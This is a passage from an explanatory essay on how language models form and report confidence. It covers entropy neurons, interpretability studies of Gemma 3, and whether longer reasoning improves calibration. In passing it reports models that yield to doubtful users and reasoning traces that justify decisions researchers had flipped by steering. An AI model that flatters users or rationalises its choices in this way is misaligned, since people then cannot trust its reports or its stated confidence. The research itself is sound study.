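Entropy neurons do more than this, because they are more active in some contexts than in others. If GPT-2 tends to be overconfident when it copies, lowering its confidence only then can change how questions rank by confidence and improve discrimination. The adjustment still depends on how the model arrived at its prediction, not on whether the prediction is true. Stolfo and colleagues' evidence suggests that the neuron responds to a general signal that copying has taken place, but not that the network compares the copied token with another fact.

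Entropy neurons also have little effect on which token is most likely. They can lower the probability of "Austin" from 88% to 73%, but they can't by themselves replace it with "I don't know". This differs from the mechanism Batson had in mind, where the result of a check decides whether the model answers or refuses.

If late layers checked doubtful answers, we might expect those answers to develop differently across layers. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* tested this on 12 datasets and five models, using a refined version of the logit lens to read the probability of the final answer after each layer. The probability followed largely the same path for certain and uncertain answers. This counts against a special routine that starts only when an answer is uncertain, but it doesn't rule out a check that runs on every question or one that doesn't affect the answer's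 probability.

So the best-understood late-layer mechanisms amount to context-dependent rescaling. Because they don't need to examine the answer, they take little computation but are also limited.

### Is calibration cheaper than accuracy?

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page that accompanies a paper of the same title, states that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate". For example, a small model that knows no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that knows some Māori has to determine its confidence. OpenAI concludes that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits, and that this doesn't require a large model's intelligence.

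Taken literally, the claim is true. In a talk whose transcript Arize published, Santosh Vempala, who worked on the paper, pointed out that a model could give the same average probability every time and still be calibrated. This requires no computation on the question, but it is useless for deciding which questions to decline. The version of the earlier invented model that rated all 100 of its answers at 60% had the same problem.

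The Māori example has the same weakness. The small model gets every question in Māori wrong, so the same response suits all of them. Only the model that knows some Māori has to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, and OpenAI acknowledges that this takes more work.

The paper itself ties hallucination to discrimination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) imagines using a language model to sort statements into valid ones and errors, and derives a relation between the two tasks:

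rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

For instance, if a model would misclassify 10% of statements, roughly 20% or more of what it generates would be wrong. Good calibration doesn't remove this limit. Kalai and Vempala show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model has to make up some facts if it can't determine them from its training data. If it has never seen a person's birthday, for example, a calibrated model spreads its probability over all 365 dates, and the program then draws one. The reply states that date, which is almost certainly wrong, without showing the reader the uncertainty in the probabilities.

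When the model doesn't know a birthday, its probabilities are spread across many dates and none is high. Software outside the model could detect this and replace the reply without using any of the network's layers. For the model to answer "I don't know" itself, the network would have to turn the flat distribution into a higher score for that answer before the pass ends, and learning to predict text doesn't necessarily teach it to do so.

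OpenAI also gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.) The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, but its accuracy was only two points lower than o4-mini's. If o4-mini had declined the same share at random, it would have been right on about 12%. So gpt-5-thinking-mini probably does distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't, which it couldn't do if it had the same average confidence in every answer. Some of the difference may also come from what the two models know. Both models reason in writing before they answer, so they can use many forward passes to decide whether to answer. The result shows that a model can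 discriminate well without losing much accuracy, but not that it can do so in a single pass.

Ordinary training also encourages some discrimination. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their theory extends to several kinds of question. If a network can easily tell trivia from maths, it can lower its loss by adjusting its confidence separately on each, so it should end up calibrated on both. By the same reasoning, a network that can tell familiar names from obscure ones should be calibrated within each group. If its accuracy differs between the groups, its confidence should differ too, rather than staying at 60% on every question.

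How far this goes depends on what the network can detect in time. It can detect early in the pass that a name is obscure. It is harder to detect whether "Chicago" is Barack Obama's birthplace or just a city that often appears near his name, and in Cheang and colleagues' tests the answer's probability didn't help distinguish the two. The association that produces the wrong answer also makes it probable. To lower its confidence for the right reason, the network would need some other fact about Obama's birth and would have to compare it with "Chicago" in the remaining layers.

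## Gemma 3: confidence formed just after the answer

Once a model has written "Chicago", the next forward pass can compare the word with whatever else the network has stored about Obama, but the model might make that comparison only when a user asks how sure it is.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated when a model forms the confidence it later states in words. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model from Google DeepMind, their employer. They found that Gemma forms an assessment of its answer at the first token after the answer, before it is asked for one.

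### Computed when asked, or stored earlier?

The researchers first had Gemma answer trivia questions, always picking the most likely token. For each question, they then wrote a second prompt containing the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, and an instruction to rate the answer's chance of being right in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and Gemma had to give its rating without first writing out any reasoning. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

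Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses:

- *Just-in-time computation*: Gemma works out its confidence at the final colon, by looking back at the question and the answer once it has read the instruction.
- *Cached retrieval*: Gemma works out its confidence as it processes the answer, stores it in a hidden state, and retrieves it when the rating is due.

The order of the tokens makes it possible to tell these apart. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instruction below it. If that state already determines the rating, Gemma formed its confidence before it reached the request. (The prompt does open by announcing a question and an answer that Gemma gave earlier, which may hint that an evaluation is coming.)

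The paper points out that a transformer computes the same hidden states whether it has just written an answer or is given it in the prompt. This holds only if all the earlier text is the same, and in these experiments it differed because the rating instructions came before the answers when Gemma wrote them. Strictly speaking, then, the experiments study how Gemma reads its answer back.

### Changing hidden states one at a time

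The researchers changed single hidden states in three ways and recorded what happened to the rating.

*Steering* means pushing a hidden state towards high or low confidence. To find the direction, the researchers averaged the states for 25 questions with very high confidence ratings and for 25 with very low ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

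For *patching*, the researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered Gemma's ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer. If the rating recovers, that state holds enough information to produce it.

In the third method, *noising*, the researchers do the reverse. They leave the answer intact and overwrite one hidden state with an average. If Gemma's rating changes, the rating depended on that state.

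| Position | Steering | Patching | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Line break just after the answer | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, most at layer 25 | Some disruption, most at layer 25 |
| The token after the line break | No effect | No recovery | No effect |
| Final colon, where the rating is due | Strongest at layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery in late layers | Some disruption, after layer 30 |

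The line break affects the rating, but the position next to it doesn't, and the effect appears several layers earlier at the line break than at the final colon. Cached retrieval predicts this order. However, repairing the line break at layer 25 restored only 24% of the lost confidence, while every other position still carried the damaged answer.

These pushes were also much weaker than the one that changed refusals in Gemma 2, which was about twice as large as the hidden state. The two main strengths here were 6% and 15% of the hidden state's size. The weaker push kept the states within the range that Gemma normally produces, and the stronger one moved them slightly beyond it.

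### Swapping states and blocking attention

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the line break just after the answer carries information about confidence, or only the answer itself, with confidence computed entirely at the final colon. They moved this state from one question to another with a different answer. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. Since the question and answer in the prompt never changed, the transplanted state must have carried some information about confidence.

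The researchers then traced the information's route by *attention blocking*, which stops one token from attending to another over a range of layers. When they stopped the final colon from attending to the question and the answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases. Blocking an irrelevant token changed it just as often, so the model doesn't seem to assess the answer afresh at the colon.

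However, blocking attention from the colon to the line break also had no effect. The original prompt has more than a hundred tokens between the two, and the information can travel through those. With a much shorter prompt, where the rating was a digit from 0 to 9, the same intervention changed 21% of ratings, mostly when it covered layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. So information passes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

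With either block in place, about four in five ratings stayed the same, so this can't be the only route. The last token of the answer matters too. In the original prompt, 50% of ratings changed when no later token could read it, but only 20% changed when the line break alone could still read it. Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant mechanism in the settings they studied, but do not rule out others.

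### First-order and second-order confidence

The researchers also trained probes to predict Gemma's rating from its hidden states. The probes accounted for about 20% of the variation in the ratings (R² ≈ 0.2) at the colon before the answer and about 75% at the line break after it.

Token probabilities predicted the rating poorly. The researchers summarised the probabilities of the answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. All six together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the line-break state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. (The total of 48% is lower than the 0.75 above, probably because the two analyses fitted their probes with different settings.)

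This bears on a distinction between two accounts of confidence in research on human and animal decisions. In a *first-order* account, one signal produces both the choice and the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the token probabilities. In a *second-order* account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation, which can draw on other information and contradict the choice.

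Unlike a first-order system, a second-order system can conclude that an answer it has already given is worse than some alternative. A first-order system's answer is by definition the one with the most support, though the system can still report low confidence in it. If "Canberra" has a probability of 40% and four other cities have 15% each, it can report that Canberra is probably wrong, but it has no grounds for preferring any of the other four.

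Kumaran and colleagues favour the second-order account. Stated confidence does contain much that token probabilities don't, and Gemma forms it far below the final-layer neurons that rescale those probabilities. But the extra content doesn't necessarily make stated confidence more accurate. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for the stated ratings. Some of the additional 38% may reflect rating habits, such as a tendency to express caution on certain subjects. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in the first and second prompts correlated at only 0.63, so the wording around a question also affects the ratings.

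The null results before the answer also show only that Gemma doesn't draw its stated confidence from the colon just before the answer. The rating prompt already contains the answer, so changing the state at that colon can't change what Gemma answered, and every later token can attend to the answer directly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the network could have predicted at the colon. Probes on the question alone gave usable forecasts of success in several models, and even an R² of 0.2 indicates some information.

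### Other prompts, datasets and models

The main pattern reappeared when Gemma rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and on a set of maths problems of which it solved 40%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, patching gave a similar result, but the swaps produced only a statistically insignificant trend, and only when a low-confidence question received the state from a high-confidence one. The researchers suggest that this imbalance may come from Gemma's mostly high ratings on MMLU.

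Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, showed the same contrast between the line break and its neighbour, but steering had weaker effects. Its ratings were better calibrated (ECE 0.06) than Gemma's but worse at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.65).

The third model, Mistral AI's Magistral Small, reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping again pointed to the line break after the final answer, but noising that position had no effect. Probes showed that information about confidence builds up over the reasoning trace and peaks at its last token, where it is about as strong as at the line break. The trace usually mentions the answer before the model states it formally, so noising the line break probably leaves other copies of the information intact. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", so the researchers had to choose examples from the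 extremes to get a contrast.

### Why the assessment comes after the answer

A shortage of layers would explain this timing. The line-break state has its greatest influence at about layer 25, so Gemma needs roughly 25 layers to assess an answer that it can read from the bottom. If it had to run an equally long check in the pass that produces the answer, the answer would have to be ready by about layer 37 of 62, even before we count the layers needed for output. The models in the back-patching study ranked their answer first only 4 to 14 layers from the top. (The estimate is generous to the conjecture, because Gemma spends some of those 25 layers putting the pieces of a name together, and a same-pass check might not need to.)

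The timing also has a simpler explanation, which is that there is no particular answer to assess until one is sampled. In the example of Canberra and Sydney, a network could assess both cities in advance, but it would have to store both assessments and select one afterwards. Assessing only the sampled answer takes less computation, and this would be true even if the network had a thousand layers.

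In these experiments, the program always took Gemma's most likely token instead of sampling. But a forward pass contains no information about which rule the program will apply to its output, so a network that had learned to assess its confidence only after a token is chosen would do the same here. Even without sampling, the first pass determines only the first token of a name or title, and the rest depends on later passes.

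One steering result fits this second explanation better. Steering at the first token of the answer had no effect on the rating, while steering at the last token did. When Gemma processes the first token, it already has the start of the answer as input and a whole new pass to work with. A lack of depth therefore doesn't explain why the assessment would wait until the end of the answer, but the need for a complete answer does.

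To separate the two explanations, researchers could use questions with one-token answers to which the model gives nearly 100% probability, so that sampling and later tokens add almost no uncertainty. They could then compare answers that form in early layers with those that form in late ones. If depth is the limit, an assessment should appear before the answer only in the early group. If the network can assess an answer only after it has been written, neither group should show an assessment beforehand.

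### Catching and correcting mistakes

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) counts how often Gemma 3 27B takes back right answers as well as wrong ones, a count missing from Batson's story of Claude backing down over the Karpathy paper. The researchers showed the model its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

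Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Since about three quarters of its answers were right, roughly five in six rejections were justified. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. So reviewing a written answer can help, although Gemma still endorsed two thirds of its mistakes, unlike a model that gives way whenever a user sounds doubtful.

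Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had planted than at rejecting its own. Discrimination, measured by d′ (zero if the verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones), was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible planted ones and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The check therefore works on text that Gemma never produced. It seems to assess any answer on the page, and it is weakest on the errors that are most plausible to the model.

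The researchers then tried to predict which of its own errors Gemma would reject. Token probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Gemma's stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe on the line-break state reached 0.96. These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is correct. The verdict is therefore largely settled at the line break, before Gemma processes the question that prompts it.

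Patching gave similar results. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages removed nearly all of Gemma's ability to detect errors, and restoring the line-break state at layer 30 brought back about 74% of it. Overwriting that state alone did not reduce error detection, because the last token of the answer holds much of the same information. When the researchers overwrote both, detection at layer 27 fell more than when they overwrote only the last answer token. The line-break state is therefore sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it.

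Kumaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that the line-break state reflects whether Gemma has the knowledge to fix a mistake. They compare this to recognition, which can succeed where recall has failed. Their evidence comes from 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of which it corrected. Neither its stated confidence nor its verdict predicted which ones, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.53. The line-break state did slightly better, at 0.61.

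An AUROC of 0.61 is weak support for that. The result was stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.77, and for planted answers in Gemma, at 0.81 to 0.86. But when an answer was planted, Gemma may have known the right one all along, so it could succeed without recovering from failed recall. A first-order system could also correct some of its errors by rejecting its top answer and giving the runner-up. Comparing each second answer with the runner-up from the first attempt would show how many corrections need a separate evaluation.

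### Declining before the answer

A refusal has to replace the answer, so whatever controls it must be ready before the model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied refusals on 1,000 four-option factual questions. One asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, two less famous names and an unrelated distractor, "Golden Gate". The models had to reply with a single digit. In a second round they could also choose 5 to decline, so the answer and the refusal competed for the same token, as in Batson's description.

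The probability a model assigned to its chosen option in the first round, rescaled to improve calibration, predicted whether it would decline to answer in the second. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, this probability influenced the decision about ten times as much as the difficulty of the question did. But GPT-4o used this probability rather badly. It declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, compared with 64% when it answered everything. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for the same probabilities, and by a rough calculation, keeping only the most confident 43% of answers would have given an accuracy above 90%. The instructions may partly explain the poor result, since they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

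The researchers also steered Gemma at the last token before its answer. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect peaked at about layer 31, halfway through the network.

Steering at the same kind of position had no effect on stated confidence. The state before the answer matters when the model must make its decision at that token, but when the rating comes later, the model can use the answer itself.

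The experiment's support for the word "confidence" is less clear. The researchers built the steering direction from questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining and questions on which it barely did. Steering along that direction should change how often Gemma declines, whatever else the direction represents. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to answering, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of option 5. Gemma declines whenever option 5 is the most probable, so the explanation partly restates the result.

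The extra refusals were also not very selective. Under the strongest push towards caution, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59% of those right. Under the strongest push the other way, it answered 93% and got 54% right. If the first group of questions falls within the second, Gemma would have been right on about half of the questions it declined only under the cautious setting. A user would lose many correct answers for reasons other than a shortage of capacity.

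Gemma builds the signal while it reads the options, before it answers. Probes at the last token before the answer explained 58% of the variation in its rescaled probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence, while probes at the last token of the question, before the options, explained almost nothing. The options enter at the bottom layer, just as a written answer does, so the network can assess each one before it has to choose. This experiment doesn't test Batson's conjecture, which concerns an answer that the network has to recall by itself.

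Stated confidence also helped to predict refusals in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for the rescaled probabilities. This can't show when the signal forms, because the models gave those ratings in a separate pass, with their chosen answer in the prompt. The pre-answer state predicted whether Gemma's answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the answer's probability, at 0.62.

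### How much the hidden states add

If a hidden state after the answer contains an assessment that token probabilities lack, it should improve error detection even when all the simpler signals are available. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this improvement in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They used the hidden states at the answer's own tokens, about 70% of the way up the network.

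Their two tasks were recalling the code for a type of cyberattack or software weakness, where an error meant a code that doesn't exist, and a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The baseline combined the question, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities and the model's agreement with itself over repeated attempts. On the recall task, it also included the model's explicit confidence. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors.

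| Model and task | Baseline without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On the recall task, the hidden states score well on their own but add almost nothing to the baseline. The task left little room for improvement because the same codes appear in both the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the code already reached 0.98.

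On multiple choice, the hidden states added 0.03 for Qwen and 0.06 for Llama. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues added the full text of its replies to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.04. When they instead removed the token probabilities and the repeated attempts from the baselines, the baselines dropped to about 0.56 and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.22–0.26. So most of the information about errors in the hidden states is also in those two signals.

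That is compatible with the 38% in Gemma, which concerned the model's stated confidence. Li and colleagues measured whether the answer was right, and there the additional information is much smaller. The hidden state does have a practical advantage, because measuring agreement took six replies to each question. On multiple choice, a probe on a single reply did about as well as the whole baseline for Qwen and better for Llama, so a developer could use it there without generating the other five. On recall, the probe did worse than the baseline for both models.

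## Reasoning first: does more computation improve the verdict?

Gemma forms most of its assessment within a few forward passes of its answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first can spend hundreds or thousands of passes on a question, and each pass can use what the earlier ones wrote. Batson suggested this as a remedy, and it eases the limit set by the fixed number of layers in each pass. But longer reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

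### How writing eases the layer limit

Suppose a model has to say where Barack Obama was born and first writes "maybe Chicago" in a reasoning trace. Later passes can use that word from the first layer onward, as they can with a written answer. The model might then write that Obama grew up in Hawaii, and a later pass can compare the two places before the model commits to an answer. Each step still has to fit into one pass, but the network's depth no longer limits the number of sequential steps. Each pass also gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored only in its lower layers.

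The gain depends on what the model writes. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) cut off models' reasoning at set lengths and recorded the answer each model then favoured. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% right without reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048 and 76.6% with 8,192. Replacing the reasoning with equally long reasoning about another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points. If the gain came only from extra tokens, like the dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiment, this replacement would not have lowered accuracy.

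Reasoning first takes time as well as computation. The model generates tokens one at a time, so a 2,000-token trace takes 2,000 forward passes before the user sees a one-word answer. At 50 tokens a second, the user waits 40 seconds.

### DeepSeek with and without reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, measured how the length of a model's reasoning affects its self-assessment. They used DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek R1. Their 270 questions included 125 maths problems, and most of the rest asked for facts. The model always gave a short answer followed by its confidence as a percentage, and they varied only how long it reasoned beforehand. The program cut off the reasoning when it reached the limit. If the model tried to stop sooner, the program added "Wait" to make it continue.

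For comparison, they measured *semantic entropy*. As in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, this means grouping repeated answers by meaning, here ten per question and without reasoning. The researchers then calculate

H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is each group's share of the ten answers. H is 0 if all ten agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, so a low value means high confidence. Ten short answers take about as many tokens as one trace of 220 tokens.

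| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Factual | Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
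| Maths | Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Maths | Stated confidence after reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Maths | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changed how many the model got right, yet it raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.66 to 0.84. On maths, reasoning improved both the answers and the model's assessment of them, and stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to come close to semantic entropy.

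The model remained overconfident. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, its average confidence fell to about 80% for wrong answers and stayed near 95% for right ones.

The result without reasoning also shows that post-answer confidence can be unreliable. R1-32B's ratings were little better than guesses, even though the answer was already in the text. Gemma's ratings were better in a similar position. Because R1-32B has learned to reason before it answers, skipping that step may hurt its ratings more than an ordinary chat model's.

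Podolak and Verma consider two explanations. The model might have a hidden estimate of its own uncertainty that it can read out. Or it might have to sample from itself, using the trace to bring up alternative answers and summarising how much they disagree. Podolak and Verma favour the second explanation. In one trace, the model has to name the city with the Fitzwilliam Museum. It considers London, moves to Cambridge, rules out Oxford because the Ashmolean is there, and settles on Cambridge with 95% confidence.

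To test this, they gave the traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's final answer. They used the entropy of its prediction to measure uncertainty. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this entropy separated DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that almost all of the confidence signal is in the text.

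That goes too far, because the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so the answers rated doubtful by one were often not those rated doubtful by the other. GPT-4o-mini may also know some of the facts itself, and the prompt for its list of options asked for the correct answer even if the trace never mentioned it. The results do show that the reasoning model put little of its uncertainty into words until it had reasoned. The instructions may have contributed to this, because they told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it went. The model may still have had a hidden estimate before reasoning, since probes find such signals in other models at that stage.

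Other tests also link reasoning to better self-assessment. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that even models without special training in reasoning became better calibrated after seeing three examples of slow, exploratory thinking. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy in reasoning models than in others, although models grew more overconfident as one of the tasks got harder. In the HARISSA tests on Qwen 3.5 4B, a 2026 model, the post-answer probe did better with thinking mode on.

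### Signals of correctness inside the trace

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning traces at such words into pieces that each contained an intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers trained a probe to predict that judgment from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece.

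In an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's traces, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder MATH problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Across six models and four datasets, its ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The signal carried over only partly between subjects, since a probe trained on GSM8K reached 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

The probe also picked up some signal before the model wrote the intermediate answer. Its accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a piece and was 14% lower a tenth of the way in. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy here, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would do nearly as well as the peak.

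Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. Stopping at the first intermediate answer that the probe rated above 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and got 88.2% of the MATH problems right, compared with 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 used 19% fewer tokens without reducing accuracy. Stopping every trace after the same number of intermediate answers got 82.5% right, compared with 87.4% for the probe's rule at a similar number of tokens.

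They conclude that reasoning models represent whether their answers are right but fail to use this information efficiently. The savings show that the models often kept reasoning after reaching a good answer. But this probe, too, may partly detect how easy a problem is. Comparing it with a probe on the question alone would show how much the trace adds.

### Can reasoning stop once the answer is readable?

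Stopping early is safe only if the rest of the reasoning trace wouldn't have improved the answer. Written reasoning can make a base model's answer probabilities poorly calibrated because the model can't predict its conclusion from the question. So it matters how far into the trace the conclusion becomes predictable.

On easy questions, that can happen very early. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes could often read a model's final answer well before the reasoning ended. In one trace about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was very confident from the first step, while the model was still writing that it needed to recall the term. The paper uses the probe's confidence to stop reasoning early on MMLU.

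The reasoning a model writes after an early decision is poor evidence that the decision is right if the model can argue convincingly for either choice. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether models would call an external tool, in some cases before the first reasoning token. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision instead of arguing against it.

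Other decisions form late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can abstain from acting, probes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning reached AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that used only text. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.976, though by then it may have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written.

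A probe may be able to read an answer that the model hasn't decided on. A model that weighs several candidates as it reasons has to name them, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows that a probe may detect only the name that comes next. Just before a model mentioned an intermediate candidate, probes recovered that candidate far more accurately than the final answer. This held in two model families on one task and in Qwen3.5-4B on another, but the paper also reports a setting where the final answer was easier to read. A program that stops the reasoning at the first readable answer could therefore return a candidate that the model was about to reject.

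High probability doesn't remove that risk. Carlon and colleagues found that when they interrupted the reasoning early, models often gave most of the probability to a wrong option. They also found that in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models, finished low- and medium-effort reasoning gave answers 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length, mainly because the high-effort runs hadn't finished. High-effort reasoning could reach higher accuracy when allowed to finish.

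### When longer reasoning raises overconfidence

Models reason longer on hard questions, so comparing long traces with short ones isn't enough to show the effect of length. After 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still working on only 18.7% of its attempts at GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those are probably the questions it finds hardest, so high confidence on them would look like an effect of length. The better studies therefore set the amount of reasoning themselves.

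Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked reasoning models how confident experts are in statements on climate and health. The models answered correctly 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. Letting a model search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%. A model that never learned what the experts wrote can find it by searching, but further reasoning can only produce more reasons for a guess. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that extra reasoning doesn't always improve a model's estimates.

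*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two early-2025 models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at three levels of effort on five benchmarks. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where the models lacked many of the facts, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. These results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

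The abstract's claim best fits the results on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From the lowest level to the highest, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence, and the increase means that the models became more confident in these wrong answers. Discrimination could still have improved if their confidence in right answers rose by more, which this result doesn't show.

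That may also explain part of the conflict with Podolak and Verma, who measured AUROC, which can rise while calibration gets worse. The comparisons also use different baselines, since Podolak and Verma's largest contrast is between some reasoning and none.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite effect on tasks with several correct solutions, where a model has to find as many as it can. As the tasks got more complex, models that reasoned briefly stayed confident even though they missed more solutions, while models that reasoned at length became less confident. On such tasks, reasoning for longer means looking for more alternatives, which a useful trace should do according to the self-sampling account.

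### How a model can be persuaded by its own trace

A trace can also elaborate a single guess. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this *hypothesis lock-in*. The first few tokens of reasoning favour one answer, and every later token depends on them, so the model tends to write things that fit that answer. By the time the model states its confidence, the trace contains a long and consistent argument for the answer.

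The error is to count that argument as independent evidence. For example, a model might start out 60% sure of an answer, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It then writes three supporting points and treats each as twice as likely to come up with a right answer as with a wrong one. The odds become 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the model would have found three such points just as easily for a wrong answer, they aren't evidence, and it should still be 60% sure.

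Hiremath and Hiremath also offer proofs that confidence rises with reasoning length while accuracy doesn't. They assume that the first guess never changes and that confidence grows with consistency, which is most of what they set out to prove. In real traces, models often change their first guess.

Their experiment doesn't support the theory either. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four reasoning budgets, and ECE was 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. Calibration was best at the largest budget, where the theory predicts trouble. The paper also states that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. That can't be true of the same replies as the ECE figures, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Lock-in remains a plausible explanation for some failures, but the tool-use experiment,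 where models justified decisions that researchers had flipped, is better evidence for something like it.

### Reviewing a finished trace

A second look might help if the danger is a one-sided argument. In a new session, Mei and colleagues showed each model the question with its own earlier reasoning and answer, and had it estimate the chance that the answer was right. The model could not change the answer. With one prompt, they only asked for an assessment. With a second, they asked the model to find flaws, and with a third they did the same but hid its original confidence.

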